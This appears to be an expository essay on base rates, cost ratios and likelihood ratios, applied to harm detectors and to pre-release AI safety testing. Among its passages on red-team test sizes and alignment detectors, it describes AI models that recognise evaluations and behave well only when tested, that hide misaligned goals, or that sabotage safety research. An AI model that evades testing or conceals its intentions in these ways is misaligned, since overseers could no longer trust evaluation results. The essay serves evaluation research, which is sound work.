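A detector with a precision of 0.9% can still be useful, because an alarm raises the chance that a conversation is dangerous from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 112. Whether that is high enough to act on depends on the cost ratio.

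If L is 1,000, β is 9,999/1,000, or about 10. The alarm's likelihood ratio of 90 is well above that, so the company should act. If L is 100, β is about 100 and the company should let the conversation pass. The day's totals give the same answer. The table counts costs in units of one false alarm:

| | L = 1,000 | L = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Saved by 90 correct alarms | 90,000 | 9,000 |
| Lost to 9,999 false alarms | 9,999 | 9,999 |
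| Net effect of acting on alarms | +80,001 | −999 |

When the user of a detector sees only the alarm, acting on it is worthwhile if L exceeds the number of false alarms per correct alarm. Here that number is 111, so the break-even value of L is 111.

A Scientific American article notes that most fire alarms are false but cost little compared with the lives they save. Yet it also says that data mining for terrorist plots will fail, citing security expert Bruce Schneier's estimate of tens of millions of false alarms for every real threat. Investigating every alarm would be justified only if L were in the tens of millions. The article's conclusion may well be right, but the number of false alarms doesn't establish it without estimates of the costs of an investigation and an attack.

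L also depends on what the alarm leads to. In the United States, predictions of violence bear on parole, preventive detention and, in Texas, whether an execution may proceed, as Bokhari (2023), in *Clinical (In)Efficiency in the Prediction of Dangerous Behavior*, notes. A false alarm costs vastly more in the last case than in the first. An alarm with a precision of 0.9% might similarly justify having an employee read the conversation without justifying a call to the police. (A milder response may also avert less of the harm, which lowers the other half of the ratio.)

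### When a detector can change the decision

A detector that gives only a yes or a no provides evidence when it stays silent, too. The likelihood ratio of silence is the share of dangerous cases it misses divided by the share of safe cases it passes:

(1 − hit rate) / (1 − false-alarm rate).

For the company's detector this is 0.10/0.99, or about 0.1, so silence makes danger about a tenth as likely in odds terms.

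The detector can change the decision only if β lies between the likelihood ratios of silence and of an alarm. If β is above both, even an alarm is too weak as evidence to justify acting, so the company should pass every conversation. If β is below both, the company should treat every conversation as dangerous, even when the detector is silent.

With a base rate of 1 in 10,000, β lies between 0.1 and 90 when L is between 111 and about 99,000. If danger were ten times as common, both limits on L would fall to about a tenth, so the detector would help users with lower cost ratios. The upper limit would still be 891 times the lower one, because that factor is the alarm's likelihood ratio divided by the silence's, which depends only on the detector. A better detector would be useful over a wider range of cost ratios.

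Meehl and Rosen stated an early form of this condition for psychological tests, arguing that a test is worth using only if it leads to more correct decisions than the base rates alone would. They complained that test authors almost never reported base rates, which made most tests difficult or impossible to evaluate. In *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*, Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026) similarly want evaluations of defences against deepfake fraud to report precision at a stated base rate.

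*Base Rates and Bayes' Theorem* (Vrieze, 2016) gives an example from the MMPI, a personality questionnaire. At a certain cut-off, one of its scales flags every true case and 32% of non-cases. Where 45% of people are true cases, the scale classifies 82% of people correctly, while calling everyone a non-case would be right for 55%. Where only 16% are true cases, the scale has the same error rates but classifies 74% correctly, which is worse than the 84% from calling everyone a non-case.

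The company's detector would fail Meehl and Rosen's requirement badly, because it makes 10,009 errors a day, while passing every conversation would result in only 100. But counting correct decisions treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad (L = 1), which few people would accept for planned violence.

Changing the costs of errors can reverse the best decision to make without a test. Vrieze considers patients who have suicidal thoughts and a plan but deny any intention, about 1% of whom will die by suicide. Suppose failing to admit a patient who will die costs 225 and admitting one needlessly costs 100. Sending everyone home then has an expected cost of 2.25 per patient, while admitting everyone costs 99. With the same base rate but costs of 1,000 and 1, sending everyone home costs 10 and admitting everyone costs 0.99. Vrieze made up both sets of costs for illustration.

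A detector that fails the condition at one cut-off may satisfy it at another. If the company's detector produces normally distributed scores, a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1% imply a d′ of about 3.6. At L = 100, where acting on its alarms lost money at the original cut-off, the formula for the best cut-off gives a false-alarm rate of about 0.10% and a hit rate of 70%. The detector now produces about 70 correct alarms a day and 1,035 false ones, so its precision is still only 6%. But the correct alarms save 7,000 units and the false ones cost 1,035, so the company should use the detector.

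### One disease in three countries

Kaivanto and Steel use tuberculosis to show how far the base rate alone can move the threshold. They combine Lusted's cost ratio of 400 with a test whose d′ is 1 and apply both to the United States, Romania and Lusaka province. The formula for normally distributed scores gives these optimal rates:

| | Base rate | β | False-alarm rate | Hit rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
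| United States | 0.05% | 5.00 | 1.7% | 13.4% | 0.38% |
| Romania | 0.118% | 2.12 | 10.5% | 40.1% | 0.45% |
| Lusaka province | 0.87% | 0.28 | 77.5% | 96.0% | 1.08% |

(Kaivanto and Steel print slightly different error rates, such as 1.59% and 13.62% for the United States.)

About 99% or more of the alarms are false in all three places, even though each threshold is the best available. With L at 400, a diagnosis is worthwhile once the probability of disease exceeds 0.25%, and precision is higher than that in all three places.

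The best policy without a test also differs. In the United States, diagnosing no one costs much less than diagnosing everyone. In Lusaka the reverse is true, and testing reduces the cost by only about 3% more than diagnosing everyone would. A clinic in Lusaka that used the American cut-off would miss about 754 of the 870 sick people in every 100,000, compared with 34 at the best cut-off for Lusaka.

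Kaivanto and Steel assume the same costs everywhere so that only the base rate varies, but the true cost ratio may well differ between the three places. They also note that most Romanian cases occur within particular groups, so the national rate is too high for most Romanians. A single national cut-off would therefore be too lenient for most people and too strict for the groups at risk.

Doctors often deal with low base rates by choosing whom to test. As Scientific American explains, the disease is far more common among patients with a distinctive rash and a high fever. Vrieze compares two clinics that use the same test, with a hit rate of 87.5% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. A patient who tests positive has an 8% chance of having the disease at the clinic where 1% of patients are ill, and a 74% chance at the one where 25% are. The company could run its detector only on accounts that already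 look suspicious, which would produce fewer false alarms but miss every dangerous conversation on the other accounts.

### When safety is the rare state

If most of the models a developer might train would be dangerous, a pass is less trustworthy than a fail. Matt MacDermott worked through such a case in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a March 2025 Alignment Forum post. In his example, a developer has a list of training methods, and a method picked at random has a 10% chance of producing an aligned model, meaning one whose goals match those its developers intended. A test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones.

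A developer trains a model, tests it at the end and, if it fails, discards it and starts again with another method. The prior odds of alignment are 1 to 9 and an aligned model is nine times as likely to pass as a misaligned one, so the first model to pass has a 50% chance of being aligned. Since 18% of models pass, the developer needs between five and six training runs on average to get one that passes.

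MacDermott contrasts this with penalising the model during training whenever it fails the test. The example assumes that every misaligned model that fails is a small adjustment away from one that passes. Training would then probably make that adjustment without changing the model's goals, so the chance of alignment would stay at about 10%. The likelihood ratio of 9 applies to models that have not been trained to pass the test. In MacDermott's analogy, asking passers-by to translate a sentence is a good way to find a French speaker, but not after putting the sentence on a poster and offering a million pounds for a translation.

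The post concedes that real conditions may be worse. If 1% of models are aligned and an aligned model is only twice as likely to pass the test as a misaligned one, a model that passes has a 2% chance of being aligned. Releasing it would minimise expected cost only if shelving an aligned model were at least about 50 times as costly as releasing a misaligned one. MacDermott suggests that several independent detectors could replace one good one. With these numbers, a model would have to pass seven independent tests before it was more likely aligned than not.

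One commenter objected that the methods on the list probably succeed or fail together, since alignment may be easy or hard in general. MacDermott replied that testing would still help whenever some methods work and others don't. But the objection matters if a developer keeps trying methods until a model passes. If no method works, each misaligned model still has a 10% chance of passing, so one will eventually pass. A long run of failures before a pass is therefore a reason to trust the pass less.

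A reply on the same forum, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, disputes the sharp line between training and testing. It argues that ordinary training objectives already include many rough indicators of alignment, and that some indicators are more useful in training while others are better kept for testing. In Bayesian terms, training on a good indicator could raise the base rate of aligned models, which at 1% is the main obstacle. The developer would still need a test that played no part in training, because only that test would keep its original likelihood ratio.

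## What a clean safety test is worth when the harm is rare

Before releasing a model, developers usually test it on prompts designed to provoke harmful replies and count how many they get. If they get none, they need the likelihood ratio of that result to apply the threshold rule.

Let q₁ be the share of the prompts to which a dangerous model would give a harmful reply, and q₀ the smaller share for a safe model. A dangerous model gets through one prompt without harm with probability 1 − q₁. If the prompts are independent trials, it gets through n of them with probability (1 − q₁)ⁿ. Dividing by the same expression for a safe model gives

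likelihood ratio of a clean result = [(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]ⁿ.

When both rates are small, the likelihood ratio is close to exp(−n(q₁ − q₀)), where n(q₁ − q₀) is the expected number of extra harmful replies from the dangerous model. When that number is far below one, the ratio is close to 1 and the clean result is hardly evidence. For a test of fixed size, the ratio therefore approaches 1 as the harm gets rarer.

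Bandana Kaur's *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* applies the formula to a test of 520 prompts, the size of a widely used set called AdvBench. If a dangerous model responds harmfully to 0.1% of prompts and a safe one to 0.05%, a clean result has a likelihood ratio of 0.77. A developer who gave a new model a 10% chance of being dangerous would lower that to 7.9% after a clean result.

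### How many prompts a developer needs

Release requires a likelihood ratio no higher than β, which was 0.01 in Kaur's example of even prior odds and a cost ratio of 100. Setting the formula equal to β and solving for n gives approximately

n = ln(1/β) / (q₁ − q₀).

The table uses Kaur's assumption that a safe model produces half as many harmful replies as a dangerous one. The two middle columns give likelihood ratios for a test of 520 prompts.

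| Harm rate of a dangerous model | No harmful replies | Exactly one harmful reply | Prompts needed for a clean result to reach 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.07 | 0.15 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 0.77 | 1.54 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 0.97 | 1.95 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 0.997 | 1.99 | 921,028 |

The required number of prompts depends much more on the harm rate than on the prior or the costs, which enter only through a logarithm. At a harm rate of 0.01%, the test needs about 92,000 prompts. That rises to 138,000 if a miss is ten times as costly, but to 921,000 if the harm is ten times rarer. These figures assume that a safe model sometimes produces the harm too. If it never did, about half as many prompts would be enough.

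Kaur treats 100,000 prompts as a practical limit on test size. A clean test of that size can't halve the odds of danger if a dangerous model's harm rate is below about 0.0014%. For harms that rare, Kaur recommends that developers stop asking for larger tests and look for other kinds of evidence.

### When one failure outweighs a clean sheet

The likelihood ratio of exactly one harmful reply is

(q₁/q₀) × [(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]ⁿ⁻¹.

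If a dangerous model's harm rate is 0.133%, one failure in a 520-prompt test raises the odds of danger by the same factor that a clean result lowers them. At lower harm rates, one failure is stronger evidence than a clean result. At 0.001%, one failure doubles the odds of danger, while a clean result lowers them by only 0.3%.

If a dangerous model's harm rate is above 0.133%, a clean test is stronger evidence than a single failure. Above about twice that rate, even a single failure is evidence of safety. At a harm rate of 1%, a dangerous model would be expected to produce about five harmful replies and a safe one between two and three, so a model that produced only one had fewer than expected from either.

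These figures apply when a developer wants to know how often a model does harm, not whether it can produce a particular harmful output at all. One failure that testers can reproduce is almost enough to prove that the model can produce that output, but a clean test doesn't rule it out.

### Eight test suites

Kaur checked eight widely used test suites against these requirements. The audit used only the number of prompts in each suite and assumed the harm rates, so it does not measure prompt quality. The suites also differ in purpose. XSTest, for example, measures how often a model refuses harmless requests.

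If a dangerous model gives harmful replies to 1% of prompts, seven of the eight suites are large enough that it would have less than a 5% chance of a clean result. At a rate of 0.1%, it would get through AdvBench with no harmful replies 59% of the time, and through StrongREJECT, which has 313 prompts, 73% of the time. Getting that chance below 5% would take 2,995 prompts, but the largest suite has 2,100.

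Comparing two models takes still more prompts. If one model's harm rate is 1% and another's is 0.5%, the suites would detect the difference 15% to 59% of the time. A developer would need about 3,700 prompts per model to detect it 80% of the time.

A clean result puts an upper limit on the harm rate. Zero failures in 2,100 prompts means, with 95% confidence, a rate below 0.14%. But at a rate of 0.14%, a million requests a day like those in the test would still produce about 1,400 harmful replies.

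### Prompts that resemble each other

Test authors often write many variants of the same prompt, and a model that resists one variant will probably resist the others. The trials are then not independent, and the test contains less information than its size suggests. Statisticians estimate the effective number of trials as

n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ],

where m is the number of variants in each family and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. With 25 variants per family and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts are worth about 153. At a harm rate of 1%, the likelihood ratio of a clean result weakens from 0.07 to roughly 0.46. (Kaur notes that putting the effective number into the formula is only a first approximation.)

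Repeated runs have the same problem. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes 320 automated audits of each model, with 20 runs in each of 16 scenarios. If the correlation within a scenario were also 0.1, the 320 audits would give as much information as about 110 independent ones.

Kaur also found a published result that mixes up the two units. The model card for Anthropic's Claude 2 reported that four of 328 prompts led to a harmful response, but the testers sampled five responses to each prompt. The card did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, although the per-response rate is the one that matters to users.

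### Why the test must separate dangerous models from safe ones

A trial can be a whole campaign, rather than a single prompt, in which an expert tries to make the model misbehave. Then q₁ and q₀ are the chances that the campaign succeeds against a dangerous model and a safe one. In an example from Kaur, these are 90% and 10%, so a failed campaign has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. A fixed test would need about 4,400 prompts to match that at a harm rate of 0.1%. Three independent failed campaigns are enough to bring the combined ratio below 0.01.

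Now suppose the campaign also succeeds 90% of the time against safe models, perhaps because the grader marks harmless answers as harmful. A failed campaign then has a likelihood ratio of 1, and repeating it doesn't help. If the success rate against safe models is 85%, five failed campaigns have a combined likelihood ratio of 0.13, which is weaker evidence than one failure of the campaign in the first example. A high success rate is therefore evidence of a good test only if the rate is lower for safe models.

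Testers commonly report only the share of attacks that succeed. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that these rates often don't support conclusions about which system is safer, because the comparisons are between unlike things or the measurements have low validity. Testers can also easily overcount trials. An expert who sends a hundred messages, adapting each to the last reply, has run only one trial, because the messages form a single campaign.

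To measure q₁, a developer needs a model that it knows to be dangerous. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests catch them. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), which released an automated testing tool, is a partial exception. Anthropic compared its normal model with versions instructed to show ten different quirks, and the tool separated the two in nine cases. In the tenth, self-promotion, the normal model promoted itself at a similar rate.

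The comparison model also has to resemble the kind of dangerous model the test is meant to catch. Anthropic has tested whether its pre-release audits catch models trained to sabotage the company overtly, but a model that hides its intentions would presumably be harder to catch. *AuditBench* (2026) similarly warns that models that confess freely are trivial to detect and poor stand-ins for concealed misalignment. A q₁ measured on models that confess freely will be too high, which makes a clean result look more reassuring than it is.

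In *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested four Claude models in 297 scenarios where they could have sabotaged safety research, and none did so spontaneously. If the scenarios are independent trials and a safe model never sabotages, the likelihood ratio for this clean result depends heavily on how often a dangerous model would sabotage. It is 0.05 for a model that would do so 1% of the time and 0.74 for one that would do so 0.1% of the time. For a model that waits until it is confident it won't be caught, the ratio could be close to 1. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) acknowledged that an earlier round of these tests, also clean, might have missed such a model.

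### Forecasting failures that have not happened yet

Counting harmful replies doesn't measure how close the model came to giving one. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model that refuses a prompt once may give a harmful answer on the thousandth attempt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, on 313 harmful requests. The model complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave one answer to each, always choosing the most likely next word. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each, it complied at least once with 74% of them.

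Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used this variation to predict failures in much larger deployments. Their method has three steps:

1. For each test prompt, measure the elicitation probability, which is the chance that a reply to that prompt shows the harmful behaviour.
2. Take the ten highest probabilities. In a test of 1,000 prompts, the highest is an estimate of the level that one prompt in 1,000 reaches, the second highest of the level that one in 500 reaches, and so on.
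3. Convert each probability x to the score −ln(−ln x), fit a straight line to the scores against the logarithm of the number of prompts, and extend the line. Its height at 100,000 is the forecast for the worst of 100,000 prompts.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which shows that the largest values from many different distributions follow one of a few patterns. Jones and colleagues assumed one of these, the Gumbel distribution, and found that it often fitted.

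They tried the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of test sizes, starting at 100 prompts, 72% were that close, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If those two figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must typically have been wrong by a factor of thousands. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are the more worrying error because they could lead a developer to release a dangerous model.

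Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is quick to compute but misses other ways of giving the same information. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole replies and searched them for a keyword. When no test prompt had an elicitation probability above 50% but a prompt in the larger set did, the forecast was correct in predicting such a prompt 75% of the time.

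The method assumes that test prompts and later prompts come from the same distribution, and that the line stays straight beyond the data. Jones and colleagues checked it on sets at most a thousand times larger than the test, but a deployed model may receive billions of queries a day. They also note that fitting the line to ten points makes it sensitive to which prompts were in the test, and that attackers may adapt to the model.

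Angell and colleagues developed a method that doesn't need a hand-picked sentence. They altered a copy of the model to make harmful replies more common, sampled replies from a mixture of the original and the altered copy, and weighted each reply to correct for how much more likely the alteration had made it. This let them estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples, though the method requires access to the model's internals. They also found that harmless-looking changes of wording could shift the probability of a harmful reply by orders of magnitude. For one request, it rose from about one in a million to 19%.

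### Test prompts and real use

A clean test puts an upper bound on the harm rate only for prompts like those in the test. If the harm arises mainly from requests that the test barely covers, the model could pass every test prompt and still fail often in use. Kaur compared two public test sets with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. But those queries came from ordinary use, and the test prompts may be closer to what attackers send.

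In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI tried to remove the difference by replaying real conversations. They took conversations with an earlier model and had the new model write the next reply. For behaviours whose frequency later changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. Its worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for using the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 and the actual rate was 35.2.

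Tests with realistic prompts can still miss rare failures. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of a million. By the formula above, a model with that flaw would pass such a test 90% of the time. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate small probabilities in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* by breaking them into a chain of larger ones. However, they use artificial prompts and caution that their figures do not estimate rates in deployment.

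### Models that recognise a test

A dangerous model might also behave well because it recognises the test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to tell test transcripts from real ones and measured AUROCs between 0.76 and 0.89. Newer models from each major developer did better than older ones. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify its own transcripts, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The rate for replayed conversations was much closer to the rate for real ones.

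The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. In *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark of models that control robots, one model acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where its reasoning mentioned a possible test and in 39% of the others. That difference could partly reflect which episodes looked like tests. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments that inserted or removed such reasoning directly. One found that this changed how often models acted covertly, while another found at most small effects on open-weight models' answers.

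Some testers discard runs in which the model seems to have noticed the test, as the *Beam Model Technical Report* describes, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. If a dangerous model has a 20% chance of recognising the whole test and behaving well throughout, its chance of a clean result is at least 20%, however many prompts the developer adds, so the likelihood ratio can't fall below 0.2. To get the ratio down to 0.01, the developer would first have to get the chance of such concealment below 1%.

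## When a missed catastrophe costs far more than a false alarm

A developer who thinks a dangerous model could kill millions of people might set L at a million or more. The probability threshold, 1/(1 + L), is then very close to 1/L, so making L ten times larger divides the threshold by ten. It also divides β by ten. But when scores are normally distributed, the best cut-off score depends on the logarithm of β, so it changes much less.

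The table shows this at a base rate of 1 in 10,000 for the screening company's detector, which has a d′ of about 3.6. It assumes the company can set the cut-off at any score.

| L | Probability threshold | β | Cut-off | False-alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 100 | 3.08 | 0.10% | 30% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 1 | 1.80 | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| 1 million | 0.0001% | 0.01 | 0.53 | 30% | 0.10% |
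| 100 million | 0.000001% | 0.0001 | −0.75 | 77% | 0.0007% |

Each hundredfold increase in L lowers the cut-off by only 1.28 standard deviations. But most safe conversations have scores between −1 and 1, so once the cut-off reaches that range, lowering it slightly further flags many more of them.

In the second row, danger is rare but a miss is far worse than a false alarm, and the two cancel. The same happens if danger is a hundred times rarer and a miss a hundred times worse. With a base rate of one in a million and L at a million, β is 999,999/1,000,000, so any evidence that even slightly favours danger justifies an alarm. Because β depends on both the base rate and L, it is not enough to argue that a danger is too rare to act on or too terrible to ignore.

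### When silence no longer clears a conversation

If the detector has its original hit rate of 90% and false-alarm rate of 1%, and the company sees only whether it raised an alarm, the company should flag every conversation once L passes about 99,000. β is then below even the likelihood ratio of silence. Above that boundary, the detector would not affect what the company does, so paying for it would waste money unless the company could improve it or find a cheaper response than a full alarm, such as further checks.

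A graded score avoids this only if dangerous conversations almost never score low. That holds in the far tail of the normal distribution used for the table, so the company still clears 23% of safe conversations when L is 100 million. If one dangerous user in a thousand disguised a request so well that it scored like a safe one, no score would have a likelihood ratio much below 0.001, and the company would have to flag everything once L passed about 10 million.

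The developer can reach the same boundary at a much lower L. If a dangerous model has a 20% chance of recognising a test and behaving well throughout, the likelihood ratio of a clean result cannot fall below 0.2. With a 10% prior, β is 9/L, so if L is above 45, no number of clean results from that test would justify release.

### Losses with no upper limit

If a miss did infinite harm, both thresholds would be zero and any positive probability of danger would justify an alarm. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, the economist Martin Weitzman (2009) showed that expected losses can grow without limit even without assuming an infinite disaster. He called this result the dismal theorem.

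Weitzman's model has two periods, the present and a future about two centuries away. Future consumption is uncertain, and an extra unit of it is worth more the poorer people are. He asked how much present consumption people should give up for one guaranteed unit in the future.

If the logarithm of future consumption follows a normal distribution with a known spread, the expected value of the guaranteed unit is finite. The unit is worth more in extreme poverty, but the probability of such poverty falls faster than the unit's value rises. In practice, people must estimate the spread from a limited number of observations. Averaging over all the spreads that remain possible turns the normal distribution into a Student's t-distribution. The two are almost identical in the middle, but the t-distribution has a fat tail, where the probability of a loss falls only as a power of its size. The value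 of the guaranteed unit rises exponentially with the size of the loss, and an exponential eventually outgrows any power, so the expected value is infinite.

More data makes the tail thinner, but never thin enough to make the expected value finite, because disasters are rare and data from ordinary years contain little information about them. Weitzman made it finite by setting a minimum level of consumption, which he linked to the value society places on its own survival. He proved that, for any finite amount of data, the expected value grows without limit as the value placed on survival does. He called this a strong form of a "generalized precautionary principle" for situations where the possible losses have no known limit.

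The theorem concerns the price of future consumption, not the loss from missing a danger. But the economist William Nordhaus found that expected utility can become infinitely negative in much the same way. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, also showed that this happens only if the tail is fat relative to how quickly the harm grows. If an alarm would avert such a loss, M − A has no finite expected value and β is zero.

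### Pascal's mugging

A second argument leads to a similar conclusion without any statistics. In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagined a stranger who threatens to use magic powers to simulate and kill an enormous number of people unless given five dollars. The number can be written in a few symbols, but it has far more digits than the known universe has atoms.

Disbelieving the stranger doesn't solve the problem. One formal version of Occam's razor gives a hypothesis a lower prior the longer its shortest description is. But a slightly longer description can specify vastly more victims, so the stakes can grow much faster than the prior shrinks. Yudkowsky worried that an AI built to reason this way would let such threats override everything else. He said he would sooner doubt his grasp of rationality than pay the stranger, but he had no satisfactory solution.

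*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) turned the puzzle into a dialogue with smaller numbers. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet, whose contents are worth one happy day, and promises to repay him by magic. Pascal thinks there is a one in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger will deliver. The mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days, which makes his expected gain nearly 100 happy days, and Pascal hands over the wallet.

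Here, L is 10¹⁸ and the probability threshold is 10⁻¹⁸. Pascal's probability of 10⁻¹⁶ is a hundred times higher, so under the rule he should pay. If he had been a thousand times more sceptical, the mugger could have promised a thousand times more. Someone who wanted an AI system banned could do the same by describing ever larger disasters, as long as the listener's probability fell more slowly than the disasters grew.

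*Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* shows that the mugger's argument does not need magic. A stranger in a pub asks for a pint, and the argument relies on plausible facts about the long-term future and the tiny chance that an everyday action affects humanity's fate.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that a possible disaster should be taken seriously even at a low probability if it is large enough. It dismisses the comparison with AI, arguing that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are very far from tiny. That is a good answer for a developer who gives a new model a 10% chance of being dangerous, but it is less useful to the screening company, because the chance that any one conversation will contribute to a global disaster may well be tiny.

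### Three limits on the cost ratio

Nordhaus mainly objects to treating losses as infinite. Suppose an asteroid might hit the Earth and cause human extinction, and deflecting it would cost $10 trillion. If extinction is infinitely bad, society should pay even when the probability of impact is 10^(-1,000,000). Nordhaus thinks this is unrealistic, since societies tolerate tiny risks of ruin when removing them is extremely expensive. If the loss were instead valued at $10 quadrillion, paying would be justified only at a probability above 0.1%.

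Weitzman had anticipated this reply. He accepted that capping the loss removes the infinity, but the answer then depends on the cap. Doubling a cap of $10 quadrillion halves the threshold, and nobody knows the right figure for the end of civilisation. In his view, the only legitimate way around this is to have strong prior knowledge that limits the total damage. A company may have such knowledge about a user who wants to defraud one person, but it is much harder to get for a model that could help someone start a pandemic.

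One can check whether the cap matters in practice. Nordhaus gives the example of a building code that prohibits houses within 100 metres of a fault, based on the worst earthquake expected in a century. Planners can repeat the calculation for earthquakes ten, a hundred and a thousand times rarer. They have an answer if the distance levels off, but there is no best policy if it keeps growing, to 200, 400 and 1,000 metres. Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, concluded that the theorem's conditions don't cover a wide range of uncertain situations. In a later paper, he found that the distribution of past collapses in consumption did not have a fat enough tail to meet those conditions. Past collapses are weak evidence about a danger with no precedent, which is the kind Weitzman had in mind.

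Nordhaus also notes that an infinite expected loss need not affect the decision. If nobody can deflect the very worst asteroids, they don't affect how much to spend on deflection. Those asteroids add as much to A as to M, and the threshold depends only on the difference between the two.

L is also limited if false alarms can be catastrophic. A developer who shelves a safe model may be withholding a tool that would have helped to stop a pandemic. Suppose a miss causes a catastrophe of cost K, and a false alarm raises the chance of an equally bad catastrophe by r. As K grows, every other cost becomes negligible and

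L → K/(rK) = 1/r.

If r is one in a thousand, L can't exceed 1,000 however terrible the catastrophe is, and the probability threshold can't fall below about 0.1%. The developer should hold the model back if releasing it is more likely to cause a catastrophe than shelving a safe model is. This requires estimating r, which may be no easier than finding a cap on the loss. Yudkowsky pointed out that with stakes as large as his mugger's, even a tiny difference between the probabilities on the two sides would determine the decision.

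The remaining limit comes from having more than one danger to pay for. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, consider two disasters that will each halve future consumption unless society prevents them. Preventing either costs 35% of consumption, now and in the future. Society would be willing to give up 40% to prevent one of them, so each project passes a cost-benefit test by itself. They then calculate total welfare, where a less negative number is better:

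| Disasters prevented | Welfare |
|---|---|
| Neither | −5.00 |
| One | −4.62 |
| Both | −4.73 |

It is best to prevent exactly one disaster. Paying for the first project leaves society poorer, so any further sacrifice hurts more. Preventing the second disaster is then worth 33% of what remains but still costs 35%. Martin and Pindyck show that with five disasters it may be best to prevent only three, and not necessarily the three with the highest ratios of benefit to cost.

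The cost of a false alarm therefore depends on how many other alarms one acts on. The screening company could perhaps afford to have employees read 10,000 conversations a day. Flagging all million conversations would shut down the service, and employees who saw almost nothing but false alarms might stop taking alarms seriously. F − S rises as the company flags more, so L falls, and flagging everything is worthwhile only if the estimated harm is higher than the simple calculation suggests.

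### The chance that the analysis is wrong

All of these replies still allow someone to dismiss a danger by giving it a small enough probability. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that very small estimates are rarely credible as they stand. An expert who calculates that a catastrophe has a one-in-a-billion chance has really calculated its chance if the argument behind the estimate is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the soundness of the argument. Then

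P(X) = P(X if A) × P(A) + P(X if not A) × P(not A).

P(X) can't be lower than the second term, whatever the expert calculated. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, then P(X) is at least one in a million, which is a thousand times the expert's estimate.

If L is a million, using the expert's figure as the prior gives a β of about 1,000, so only strong evidence of danger would justify an alarm. With the floor, β is about 1. In general, a floor of f keeps β from exceeding about 1/(fL). Once L is larger than 1/f, β is below 1, so precaution is the default and only evidence of safety can overturn it.

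Ord and colleagues collected evidence that serious flaws are common. One study they cite estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in top journals. Hospitals get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though a wrong dose can kill a patient. The 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8 because its designers' model left out a reaction that supplied most of the energy.

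Their main examples are particle colliders, which some people feared might destroy the Earth. A safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York put the risk from one kind of exotic matter below two in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps, so even a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance that the argument was flawed. Tegmark and Bostrom did find a flaw, after the collider had been running for five years. The analysis had treated the Earth's survival as evidence that such collisions are safe, but observers will always find that their planet has survived. The corrected estimate was below one in a trillion per year, so the flaw had not concealed a danger.

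*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one physicist spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider would cause a black-hole disaster. If there were a one-in-10,000 chance that the reasoning was flawed, and a one-in-a-million chance of disaster if it was, the probability would be at least 10⁻¹⁰, which is 10³⁰ times higher.

The weak point is the probability of catastrophe if the safety argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues concede that for the collider "we really have very little idea" of it. They calculate that if 1,000 expected deaths were acceptable, out of 6.5 billion people, and the safety argument had a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, that probability would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it overly bold to assume this without a further argument. But a flaw in a safety argument doesn't make the activity dangerous,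 and someone with independent reasons to put the probability far lower can accept their formula and still get a negligible floor on the risk.

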